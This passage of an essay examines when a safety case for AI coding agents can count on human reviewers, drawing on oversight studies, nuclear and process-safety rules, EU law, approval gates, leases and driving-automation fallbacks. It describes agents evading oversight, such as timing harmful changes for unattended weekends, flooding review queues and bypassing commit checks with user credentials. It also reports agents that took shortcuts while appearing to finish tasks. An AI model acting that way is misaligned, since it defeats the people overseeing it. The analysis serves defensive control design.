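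*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. They pushed back after another 45.7%, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Users who had the agent write virtually all the code pushed back about as often as other users.

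Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in the open-source sessions the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. A safety argument that relies on the agent asking for help should therefore use data from the setting where the agent will work.

Counting interruptions, users objected in about half of all turns. However, most objections came after the agent had finished its turn, when users could still fix a draft but not stop an irreversible command. Frequent objections also didn't keep out security flaws. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Users can only object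 to flaws they notice, and these developers may be more careful than most because they had volunteered to publish their logs.

### Looking without finding

People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays a trace, a record of its plan, actions and reasons, along with screenshots.

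In the first study, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

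Delay also made review harder. Participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran and check on it afterwards, but the traces were long and repetitive. One said that if he didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". A delay can therefore make a response worse even when it does no other damage.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

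For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They reported its effects as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgment | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

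Participants found errors faster, but the researchers saw no meaningful improvement in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise, but they illustrate why a company shouldn't treat faster reviews as evidence that review quality has improved.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory to study how experts review agents in practice. The laboratory's team tests how well coding agents carry out ordinary research tasks. It runs the agents under preset conditions and examines their outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously. In several cases an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review revealed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a flawed reference.

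Late review does little harm there, because the team can discard a bad result. But Passi and Singh argue that to stop an agent in time, a user must also know the system's limits, be able to see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A user with a pause button may still not know when to press it. Passi and Singh's fieldwork doesn't provide response rates, but it suggests why a person who is present and willing may still respond too late.

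### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need vigilance, critical judgment and knowledge of the work itself. People who hand that work to an agent get less practice at it, so their skills fade. A long series of approval prompts also wears down their attention. As the agent improves, they have to intervene less often and are less prepared when they need to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

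They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead users to look even less closely. The agent would weaken the premise that people review its work properly, even though the review system stays in place.

Part of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. They also cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. None of this measures how the same person's oversight of an agent changes over months or years, and they call for more empirical research on the decline in different settings.

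They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges the results it returns, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents may be improving too fast for people to adjust.

Some measurements are evidence against a general decline. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, and the open-source developers kept interrupting at a steady rate. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they can still be critical when a decision seems to warrant it. The nurses improved with training. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the claim about tired attention, but it happened within single sessions, so it isn't evidence of lasting skill loss.

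The difference between tiredness and skill loss matters because rest can cure tiredness. Suppose the system sends a reviewer one alert a day about an open request, and each night's rest restores her to a 17% chance of dealing with it properly. The chance that she still hasn't done so after 25 days is below 1%. Now suppose she also loses skill, which lowers her daily chance by a tenth of its current value each day. The sum of the daily probabilities is then finite, and the chance that she never deals with the request properly is about 17%.

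If her daily chance of responding falls by only a hundredth of its value each day, the sum is still finite, but the chance that she never responds is about one in 50 million. Slow skill loss therefore barely affects the assumption that she eventually responds, but it matters much more when there is a deadline. After 100 days, her chance of dealing properly with a new request on the day it arrives has fallen from 17% to about 6%.

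## What justifies counting on a human response

Fairness can be an assumption about a system or a requirement on its builders. Van Glabbeek and Höfner note that builders usually meet the requirement through design decisions that the specification leaves open. These decisions concern the scheduler in a processor, while in an office they concern rosters, cover for absences, limits on each reviewer's load, and drills.

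Developers often sell agents to other companies, and can then only assume that the customers' staff will respond, since the customers do the hiring. The developer's safety case therefore holds only for customers who meet the requirement to provide that response, so the developer has to state the requirement precisely enough for them to check. It could write "Have someone review each flag within eight hours, every day of the year" instead of "Ensure appropriate human oversight", which is too vague to check.

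Nuclear and chemical regulators have spent decades deciding how much a safety argument may rely on a person, and they allow much less reliance than most arguments about AI agents assume.

### The first 30 minutes of a nuclear accident

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. Automatic equipment has to provide any response needed sooner. The rule covers design-basis faults, which are the faults that a nuclear plant's design has to withstand.

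The association of Western European regulators has a similar rule for reactors, but it counts the 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from when the control room shows operators that the plant needs protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

ONR's rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding and they don't yet understand what is happening. ONR did not derive its figure from measurements of how long operators take.

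Where a plant does rely on its operators, the licensee has to show that they will act early enough. Count the minutes from the moment the control room shows the fault. Let *D* be the time operators need to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, *E* the time they need to carry it out, and *L* the last moment at which it would still work. ONR's timeline then amounts to the condition

max(30, *D*) + *E* < *L*.

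Suppose the operators need 12 minutes to plan and 5 to act. They will probably finish in 17 minutes, but the licensee may count on the action only after 35. If the action is needed within 25 minutes, the plant needs an automatic system, even though the operators would probably have finished in time.

ONR allows exceptions where the task is easy. For example, a crane driver may get credit for a faster reaction because he is already at the controls, can tell when something has gone wrong, and always responds by stopping. Licensees of simpler facilities and of existing plants can also argue for shorter times, but they have to provide an analysis that includes whatever else the staff may be doing at that moment, as well as clear alarms, simple written instructions and regular training. If a licensee cannot support its claim about the operators, ONR expects it to change the plant or the claim.

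Operators may start a safety system early, but during the 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. Approval prompts for coding agents usually do the opposite, since a quick yes from a tired user removes the barrier.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with plants that relied on operators without enough evidence. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant changed its procedure for switching between sources of emergency cooling water. The new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to finish. The NRC found too little empirical evidence that they could do so in the worst case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, the practice runs left out the extra steps it would require, and the analysis ignored possible operator errors.

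After an earthquake, operators at the Prairie Island plant would need time to shut off some of the demand for cooling water. The licensee assumed they would have that time because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

The software company could make the same mistakes. It could time its reviewer on easy flags only, or assume that harm takes a day to develop because its reviews take most of a day. It also needs to explain where its figures come from. In 1995, the NRC's advisers opposed using an industry standard on operators' response times to settle the question, because the standard's technical basis was not available for review.

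### When a person counts as a layer of protection

Chemical and fuel companies use a method called layer of protection analysis, in which they list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each would fail when needed. A person who responds to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards. The Process Safety Leadership Group set out the conditions for this in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

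An alarm on a filling tank counts as a safeguard only together with an operator who notices it, works out what to do, and can stop the flow before the tank overflows. Someone must always be present to respond, and the company must write down the correct response and have its operators practise it. The time allowed must be enough for an operator who has never seen this alarm before.

The safeguard also can't share parts with whatever failed. If a faulty gauge caused the tank to overfill, an alarm that relies on that gauge gets no credit. In the simplest version of the method, an operator whose mistake started the incident gets no credit either. By the same reasoning, the software company should hesitate to use one AI model as both agent and monitor, since the monitor may overlook the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

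Even if a company meets all these conditions, it may not assume that an ordinary alarm and its operator fail less than one time in ten. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, also typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred at best, for companies that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keep checking that these work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that a company claiming a failure rate below one in ten has to treat the operator as part of a safety instrumented system, which must meet a stricter engineering standard.

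These figures are for a practised response to a clear alarm. Deciding whether code is harmful is harder, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown. A failure rate of one in ten is therefore probably optimistic for a code reviewer.

The limit on human reliability also limits what a company can prove with a single reviewer. Suppose 50 of the flagged changes each year are harmful. If the reviewer misses one in ten, five a year stay in the software. At one in a hundred, that falls to one every two years. A company that wants to miss no more than one every ten years would need a reviewer who misses one in 500, which is better than HSE accepts for any operator, so it needs another safeguard that doesn't depend on her.

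A second reviewer helps less than they would if the two reviewers' errors were independent. In that case, two people who each miss one harmful change in ten would both miss only one in a hundred. But the Process Safety Leadership Group warns that a checker may trust an experienced colleague, and that the colleague may take less care because somebody else will check. The group gives no credit for a check unless the company can explain why the second person would notice what the first one missed. It also gives no credit for informal checks, because nobody has to carry them out.

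Operators must also receive few enough alarms to deal with each one. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate that an operator can't manage effectively.

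Some sites have far exceeded these limits. Human Factors 101 quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion.

The nuclear and process industries both ask for evidence about people as well as equipment. Western European nuclear regulators want operators to regularly rehearse, in a full simulator, any action they must take in the first 30 minutes. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks for training records, emergency exercises, and some human equivalent of the functional test that engineers give a sensor. HSE wants companies to state and verify the workload and performance they claim for operators, and to monitor response times.

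### What EU law requires of overseers

A company might instead argue that its staff will respond because the law obliges them to. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe.

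In fairness terms, Article 14 makes a response possible and Article 26 requires deployers to assign someone to give it. Neither article generally requires that person to examine each output or sets a time limit for doing so. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. With some exceptions for policing and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This approval gate protects people even if nobody ever responds.

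A provider could supply the missing time limit in its instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to follow those instructions, so a requirement to review every flag within eight hours would in effect give the deployer a deadline. The threat of a penalty is a reason to expect some effort, but the safety case still needs evidence that people are meeting the deadline.

Article 73 of the Act does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After becoming aware of an incident, a provider has at most 15 days to report it, or 10 days if somebody has died, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then has 7 days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. These are bounded responses, so anyone with the dates can detect a breach.

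But the deadlines in Article 73 apply after the harm, and up to 22 days can pass between the company's discovery and the authority's action. The first deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, which may take months if nobody opens the flag.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards, which might include response times. The human oversight standard was still a confidential draft in April 2026, according to *AI Agents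 Under EU Law*.

Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to the software company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents it lists only transparency duties and cybersecurity rules. The company must already support its staff's understanding of AI, but this doesn't require anyone to read a flag.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that human oversight laws require an overseer to be present but don't ensure that the person can oversee. When a regulator demands a task that people can't reliably perform, the overseer takes the blame for a badly designed system. Htin proposes using negligence law to hold employers responsible for failing to prepare overseers. For example, a hospital that uses a diagnostic AI would be liable if it never gave its staff practice with cases in which the AI is wrong. US railway rules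 already require training on the limits of automatic train control. Liability for poor preparation would give employers a reason to run drills, and the results could serve as evidence in a safety case.

### Five conditions for relying on a reviewer

The industrial rules and the theory of fairness together suggest five conditions that a company should meet before it counts on a human response in its safety case. The list is an inference, since neither industry wrote its rules for AI agents.

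1. A review stays possible until it happens. Requests don't lapse, and the company limits how long the queue can go without a reviewer.
2. The reviewers can handle more requests than arrive.
3. The response comes before the harm. The time to raise the flag, wait for a reviewer, review the change and reverse it must add up to less than the shortest time in which the change could do damage.
4. The agent can't interfere with the monitor, the queue or the reviewers' tools, and it can't flood the queue.
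5. The company measures the response with unannounced trials.

Together, the first four conditions can replace "she eventually responds" with a deadline. Suppose the software lets at most *Q* requests wait at once, including those under review. The reviewers on duty finish *μ* requests an hour and always take the oldest first. The queue is never unattended for more than *g* hours, and such breaks are far enough apart that no request waits through two of them. A new request then has at most *Q* − 1 others ahead of it, so it gets an answer within

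*g* + *Q*/*μ* hours.

The company can set or measure each number in this formula. The second condition doesn't appear in the formula, but without it the queue would usually be full and the software would have to keep holding the agent back.

The fifth condition is needed because a reviewer may be at her desk, with a short queue, and still approve whatever she sees. In a trial, the company plants a change that looks harmful but can't do damage, and records whether a reviewer rejects it in time. If she knew about the trial in advance, it would show only how well she reviews when she expects a test.

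If reviewers fail each trial independently with probability *p*, they pass *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/10 and *n* = 29, this is just under 5%, so 29 trials without a miss give the company fairly good evidence that its reviewers fail less than one time in ten. Equally good evidence that they fail less than one time in a hundred takes 299 trials without a miss. The result applies only to harmful changes that resemble the planted ones, and only while the reviewers stay as attentive as they were during the trials. The trials therefore have to continue for as long as the agent runs, which fits the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should cover a system's whole life.

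### The conditions applied to software changes

Suppose that 30 flags arrive every hour, day and night, as in the earlier backlog. The one reviewer still handles 20 an hour, but she now works only 40 hours a week. Flagged changes enter the software immediately, and the faulty clean-up script runs 24 hours after it is flagged. This arrangement fails all five conditions.

The company then starts keeping two reviewers on duty at all times, who together handle 40 flags an hour, and never leaves the queue unattended for more than an hour. It also limits the queue to 120 requests, and its software holds back any further flagged change until there is room. By the formula, every flag gets an answer within 1 + 120/40 = 4 hours. If reversing a change takes up to another hour, the company can undo it within five hours of the flag.

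| Condition | One reviewer in office hours | Two reviewers at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Review stays possible | Nobody is there for 64 hours each weekend | Nobody is there for at most one hour |
| Capacity exceeds load | 800 reviews a week for 5,040 flags | About 6,700 reviews a week for 5,040 flags |
| Response comes before harm | A flag raised on Friday evening waits at least 64 hours, and the script runs after 24 | The reviewers reverse a harmful change within 5 hours |
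| Agent can't interfere | The agent's account can close requests | Only reviewers can close requests, and separate software limits the queue |
| Unannounced trials | None | One a day, spread over all shifts |

At one trial a day, the company needs about a month without a miss to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in ten, and about ten months to support a claim that it is below one in a hundred.

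The reviewers may well fail the trials. Each has to handle 15 flags an hour, two and a half times the rate that EEMUA 191 recommends for alarms. If 50 flagged changes a year are harmful, they make up about one flag in 5,000, so reviewers will approve almost everything and may stop looking closely. If they miss eight of the first 29 planted changes, the measured failure rate is about 28%, and the company cannot claim a rate of one in ten, however good its roster is.

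Different kinds of change also need different response deadlines. A faulty price change can overcharge customers within minutes, so a response within five hours does not prevent the harm. The company has to hold such changes until someone reviews them, or argue that they are safe without relying on the reviewer.

### Whether people are too slow and too expensive

Keeping two reviewers on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people at 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A company could reasonably object that this cancels much of what it saves by using an agent. A faster agent also needs more reviewers, about twice as many if it makes twice as many changes.

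The objection is correct that people can't check everything a fast agent does, but the difficulty of meeting the conditions is no reason to believe that people will respond when they aren't met. Some faults in nuclear plants develop faster than operators can think, so regulators require automatic protection against them. A software company that can't afford enough reviewers may still use the agent, but its safety case then can't rely on people to catch the agent's mistakes.

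The company can also send its reviewers far fewer flags. Suppose only one flag in 20 concerns a change that the company could not reverse later. Automatic checks handle the other 19, and the safety case does not rely on human review for them. The reviewers then receive 36 flags a day instead of 720. If the software also delays the irreversible changes by 24 hours, the company does not need a reviewer on duty at all times.

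Two sessions a day are then enough, one starting at nine in the morning and one at nine in the evening. Each session covers about 18 flags. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag instead of three, so a session lasts three hours and a flag normally waits at most 15 hours. On a busy day a session can run several hours longer and still finish in time. This takes about 42 hours of work a week instead of 336. The workload now depends on how many irreversible changes the agent makes, and the agent can make far more changes of other kinds without adding to it.

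Under this arrangement, no person will look at an irreversible change if the software labels it as reversible. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the labels are right, and it has to keep the agent from influencing them.

Some work can't wait 15 hours. For example, an engineer might supervise an agent while it spends 20 minutes moving a database to a new server. The company could model her job on the crane driver's by giving her no other work during the move, one clear signal to watch for, and one action to take, which is to stop the agent. She could then plausibly respond within seconds. But if the signal is that clear, software can usually stop the agent too, and under ONR's general preference for automatic protection, software should do it.

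## What is guaranteed when no one responds

Suppose the software company's reviewer leaves and nobody takes over her queue. The approval gate still keeps out every flagged change, since that guarantee never depended on her. But useful changes that the monitor flagged wait forever, and the agent never finishes any task that needs one of them.

The more work a checkpoint stops, the more the company loses when no one responds. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. If the whole agent pauses there, one unanswered request stops all its work. If only the change awaiting a response and the steps that depend on it pause, the agent can continue with other work, but it has less left to do as unanswered requests accumulate.

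### When silence counts as consent

The company could avoid losing this work by reversing the rule, so that a flagged change goes in after eight hours unless the reviewer objects. International law sometimes works this way. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its agreement on vehicle regulations of a draft regulation on automated driving. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so a party that does not respond has in effect agreed.

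The rule is reasonable for a treaty because a committee of the parties submits the text, governments have half a year to respond, and the regulation doesn't enter into force for a country that objects. A reviewer with eight hours and a long queue is in a much weaker position.

Treating silence as consent preserves a different safety property. No flagged change goes in before the eight hours are up, or after an objection made in time. If nobody responds, both good and harmful changes go in. The company therefore has to object to every harmful change to keep it out, whereas with an approval gate it has to approve every good change to let it in.

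At the earlier rate of 30 flags an hour, of which about one in 5,000 is harmful, an approval gate holds 1,920 changes over a 64-hour weekend with nobody on duty. Almost all of them are harmless. If silence counts as consent after eight hours, the 1,680 changes flagged in the first 56 hours take effect by Monday morning. About one harmful change would therefore get through every three weekends. The company might accept this for website text that it can correct on Monday, but not for scripts that delete records.

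This average also depends on harmful changes arriving at random. An agent that can choose when to propose a change can propose a harmful one on Friday evening, when reviewers are likely to be away. This timing doesn't help the agent under an approval gate, because the change can't take effect until someone approves it.

The company could require the reviewer to open the request before her silence counts as consent. That would distinguish a reviewer who read it and had no objection from one who never saw it. But the change would then have to wait until she opened it, so the company would again have an approval gate, although she would only have to open the request, not explicitly approve it.

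### Timeouts and leases

A fallback is what the system does by itself when no reply has come by the deadline. Consent by silence is one fallback, and the opposite is to withdraw the change. In the four-state drawing, withdrawal adds an arrow from *request waiting* back to *working* that requires no action from the reviewer.

With this arrow, every request ends in approval, rejection or withdrawal, whatever people do. If the agent stops all other work while it waits, progress is enough to prove this, because withdrawal is the only possible step that doesn't need the reviewer. If the agent keeps working, the proof needs justness, because the agent's other steps would satisfy progress even if the timer never went off. Those steps alone can't satisfy justness, because the timer runs independently of the agent.

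A timeout relies on one clock that keeps running and a program that acts when the time is up. The clock doesn't have to agree with any other clock.

A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that share files. When a computer reads a file from the server, it keeps a local copy and a lease for a fixed term. Before anyone else can change the file during that term, the server needs the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder has crashed and doesn't reply, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change.

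The server here treats silence as consent, which is safe because the leaseholder's right to use the old copy has expired by the time the server goes ahead. A crash therefore causes a delay but doesn't let anyone use out-of-date data, and a shorter lease shortens the delay. *Leases* found terms of about ten seconds efficient.

The company could use a lease to control an activity that is too fast for individual approvals. The reviewer might permit the agent to change product descriptions for eight hours, and renew the permission if all is well. If she disappears, the agent loses its permission within eight hours, but it can still do damage until then. A ten-minute lease would limit the damage to ten minutes, but around-the-clock operation would then take 144 renewals a day instead of three, and she would probably soon renew without looking.

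The grantor and holder of a lease may use different clocks. If the permission ends at 17:00 and the agent's clock is five minutes slow, the agent carries on until 17:05. If its clock is fast, it only stops early. The agent should therefore stop before the lease officially ends, by at least the largest possible difference between the clocks.

Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers "non-Byzantine" failures, in which a machine stops or messages get lost. It doesn't cover a machine that behaves arbitrarily, such as an agent that keeps acting after its lease expires. The company should therefore have separate software check the lease before allowing each change. If that software also issues the leases, only one clock is needed.

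### Slow or absent

When a deadline passes without a reply, the agent can't tell whether the reviewer has left or is only slow. The same difficulty underlies the theorem that ordinary fairness doesn't guarantee that machines will agree if one of them may fail.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, consider machines that have to agree on 0 or 1. As University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* summarises the problem, each machine proposes a value, and a protocol should meet three requirements. Every working machine eventually decides, no two of them decide differently, and the chosen value is one that a working machine proposed. The theorem is that no protocol can guarantee all of this under the following conditions:

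- The protocol is deterministic, so the machines never toss coins.
- Messages and steps can take any finite length of time, and the machines have no synchronised clocks to base timeouts on.
- One machine may stop without warning.

The result holds even though every message eventually arrives and no machine sends a false one. Every protocol that avoids conflicting decisions has a possible run in which the machines never decide. Such a run may be very unlikely. Fischer and colleagues also point out that solutions exist when the machines work in step and have known time limits. The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee of the liveness property, and the safety property is still achievable.

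An agent waiting for one reviewer isn't trying to reach this kind of agreement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It would apply to three ticketing servers that must agree on whether a change has approval. But the agent faces the same underlying difficulty, that a stopped machine looks just like a slow one.

No log can prove that the reviewer will never answer, so a rule that never classifies a slow reviewer as absent can never detect one who is absent. Asking her whether she is still there doesn't help, because she may be slow to answer that too.

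A guaranteed limit on an overseer's response time would let the company distinguish a slow overseer from one who has left. If she always answers within eight hours while she is employed, eight hours of silence prove that she has left. But the limit is itself an assumption about a person, and the silence could instead mean that the assumption was false. The company therefore needs a fallback that is acceptable whether she has left or is only late, even if her answer arrives an hour after the deadline.

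### Approvals that arrive late

Suppose an agent's request to make a change expires at noon, and the agent revises the change and files the request again. At one o'clock the reviewer, who opened the old version that morning, clicks "approve". If the software records only that she approved the request, not which version she approved, the revised change takes effect although nobody has read it.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that prevents this. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the password or key needed for an irreversible action, so the agent can't perform the action by itself. The software writes each decision, and the evidence behind it, into a ledger that programs can add to but can't alter. Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

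1. The steps that the workflow actually took included an approval of the required type.
2. The decision belongs to the same version of the company's policy, and the same state of the ledger, that the software fixed when the process began.
3. The change is the one that the reviewer approved. The adapter compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the content, so even a one-character edit shows up.
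4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it passes the checks for that case.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. The late click at one o'clock has no effect on the revised change, because its hash doesn't match. The gate's more precise guarantee is that no flagged change goes in unless somebody, or a rule the policy allows, approved exactly that change.

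An attacker who takes over the agent can block changes but can't forge an approval, so a hostile agent can only delay the work, as an absent reviewer would. This holds only if the agent has no other access to the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so they could bypass the adapter. They also assume that the adapter, the ledger and the software that fixes the policy are honest.

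Their evidence shows that the design is feasible, though they haven't compared it with a working approval system. They reconstructed the design's records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. In a separate test on artificial workflows, their validator accepted the sound ones and rejected those with a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type or a path that no gate covered.

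The design also allows some actions without a new reply by reusing an earlier approval. It can do this if the policy is unchanged, the new case matches the old one exactly, ignoring minor formatting differences, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. If the company's agent proposes the same change again in the same context, the change can go in without anyone responding, and the proof needs no fairness assumption. A case that doesn't match goes back to a person.

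A matching hash shows that the change is the same one the reviewer approved, but the software around it may have changed. A script that deletes files from a temporary folder may be harmless when the reviewer approves it and destructive three weeks later, after someone has moved the archive into that folder. The company could limit this risk by making approvals expire.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

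Carmakers face these choices with much shorter deadlines. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, distinguishes levels of automation partly by who provides the fallback. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a "fallback-ready user" must take over on request. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. It may be able to stop safely by itself in some situations, such as where there is a clear shoulder, but this isn't guaranteed in all of them. At Level 4 the car must always be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, typically by parking out of traffic. A safety argument for Level 3, unlike one for Level 4, therefore depends on a person responding within a bounded time.

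*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do when the driver fails to respond. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes.

| Time since the request to take over | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over, keeps driving, and suspends any films or games on its built-in displays |
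| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver still hasn't taken over: hazard lights on, braking normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone moves the car manually |

The summaries of later amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to these times.

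The ten seconds are a minimum, which protects the driver's chance to respond. The regulation sets no maximum in seconds, but a different rule limits the wait when the need to hand over is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit. The car must request the handover early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the manoeuvre stops it before that point.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system must therefore request a takeover at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently. If the car or the system fails severely, the system can start the stopping manoeuvre at once.

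The car also checks that the driver could respond before it needs a response. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. A driver who falls asleep should therefore get a request within about 45 seconds, even on an empty road. The software company could copy this by having its reviewer confirm every hour that she is on duty and holding all risky changes once she misses a check.

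*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2014) presents a method for automatically constructing controllers that warn a human operator in advance. The method starts from a specification that no controller can guarantee, because the environment can force a violation. The controller has to judge the danger of a violation from what it can observe, and call the operator at least *T* time steps before one could occur, where *T* is the time the operator needs to respond. It also has to call no more than necessary and satisfy the specification as long as no call is needed. If *T* is three steps and the environment could force a violation in five, the controller can continue for two more steps before it calls.

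This guarantee no longer holds if the operator doesn't respond within *T* steps. The rule for motorway exits covers that case by adding the time the fallback takes, *B*. A warning *T* steps ahead is enough if the operator responds, but a system that must also handle a lack of response has to warn at least *T* + *B* steps ahead.

The same calculation works for the faulty clean-up script, which runs 24 hours after the monitor flags it. If software can automatically reverse the change within an hour, the company can give its reviewer 23 hours to approve the change and have the software reverse it if she doesn't respond. The script then never runs without her approval. The proof assumes that the clock and the automatic reversal work, but it assumes nothing about when she answers. The company also loses good changes whenever she doesn't respond.

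Any argument of this kind depends on what counts as a safe fallback. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), warns that SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition could become circular. If the condition is whatever state the system can reach in the circumstances, the system always reaches it, and any car that reliably stops somewhere counts as Level 4. He proposes defining the expected stopping place by what the road and the rest of the vehicle allow, regardless of the automation's limits. Under this definition, a car that stops in a live traffic lane after a collision with a deer blinds its sensors has failed, even if that was the best it could do, because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

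The new UN rules on automated driving may have a similar gap. According to an SAE proposal of April 2026 summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text didn't define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. The software company should describe its fallback by its effects, such as "customers can still see their orders and no data is lost", because "the agent enters its fallback mode" would be true however much damage that mode does.

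### When waiting does harm

A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one that nobody controls, and held software usually does no harm. Some systems have no such resting place. Suppose an AI system controls a drip that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and a doctor has to approve every change of dose. The pressure starts to fall and the doctor doesn't answer. The hospital wanted two guarantees:

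- The dose never changes without a doctor's approval.
- The patient's blood pressure never falls below a stated limit.

If only a higher dose can stop the fall, the system can't satisfy both guarantees. Keeping the dose the same breaks the second, and raising it breaks the first. Switching the drip off would be worse. Both guarantees are safety properties, so a feasible fairness assumption can't resolve the conflict. The doctor has to answer in time, or the hospital has to decide beforehand which guarantee the system should break.

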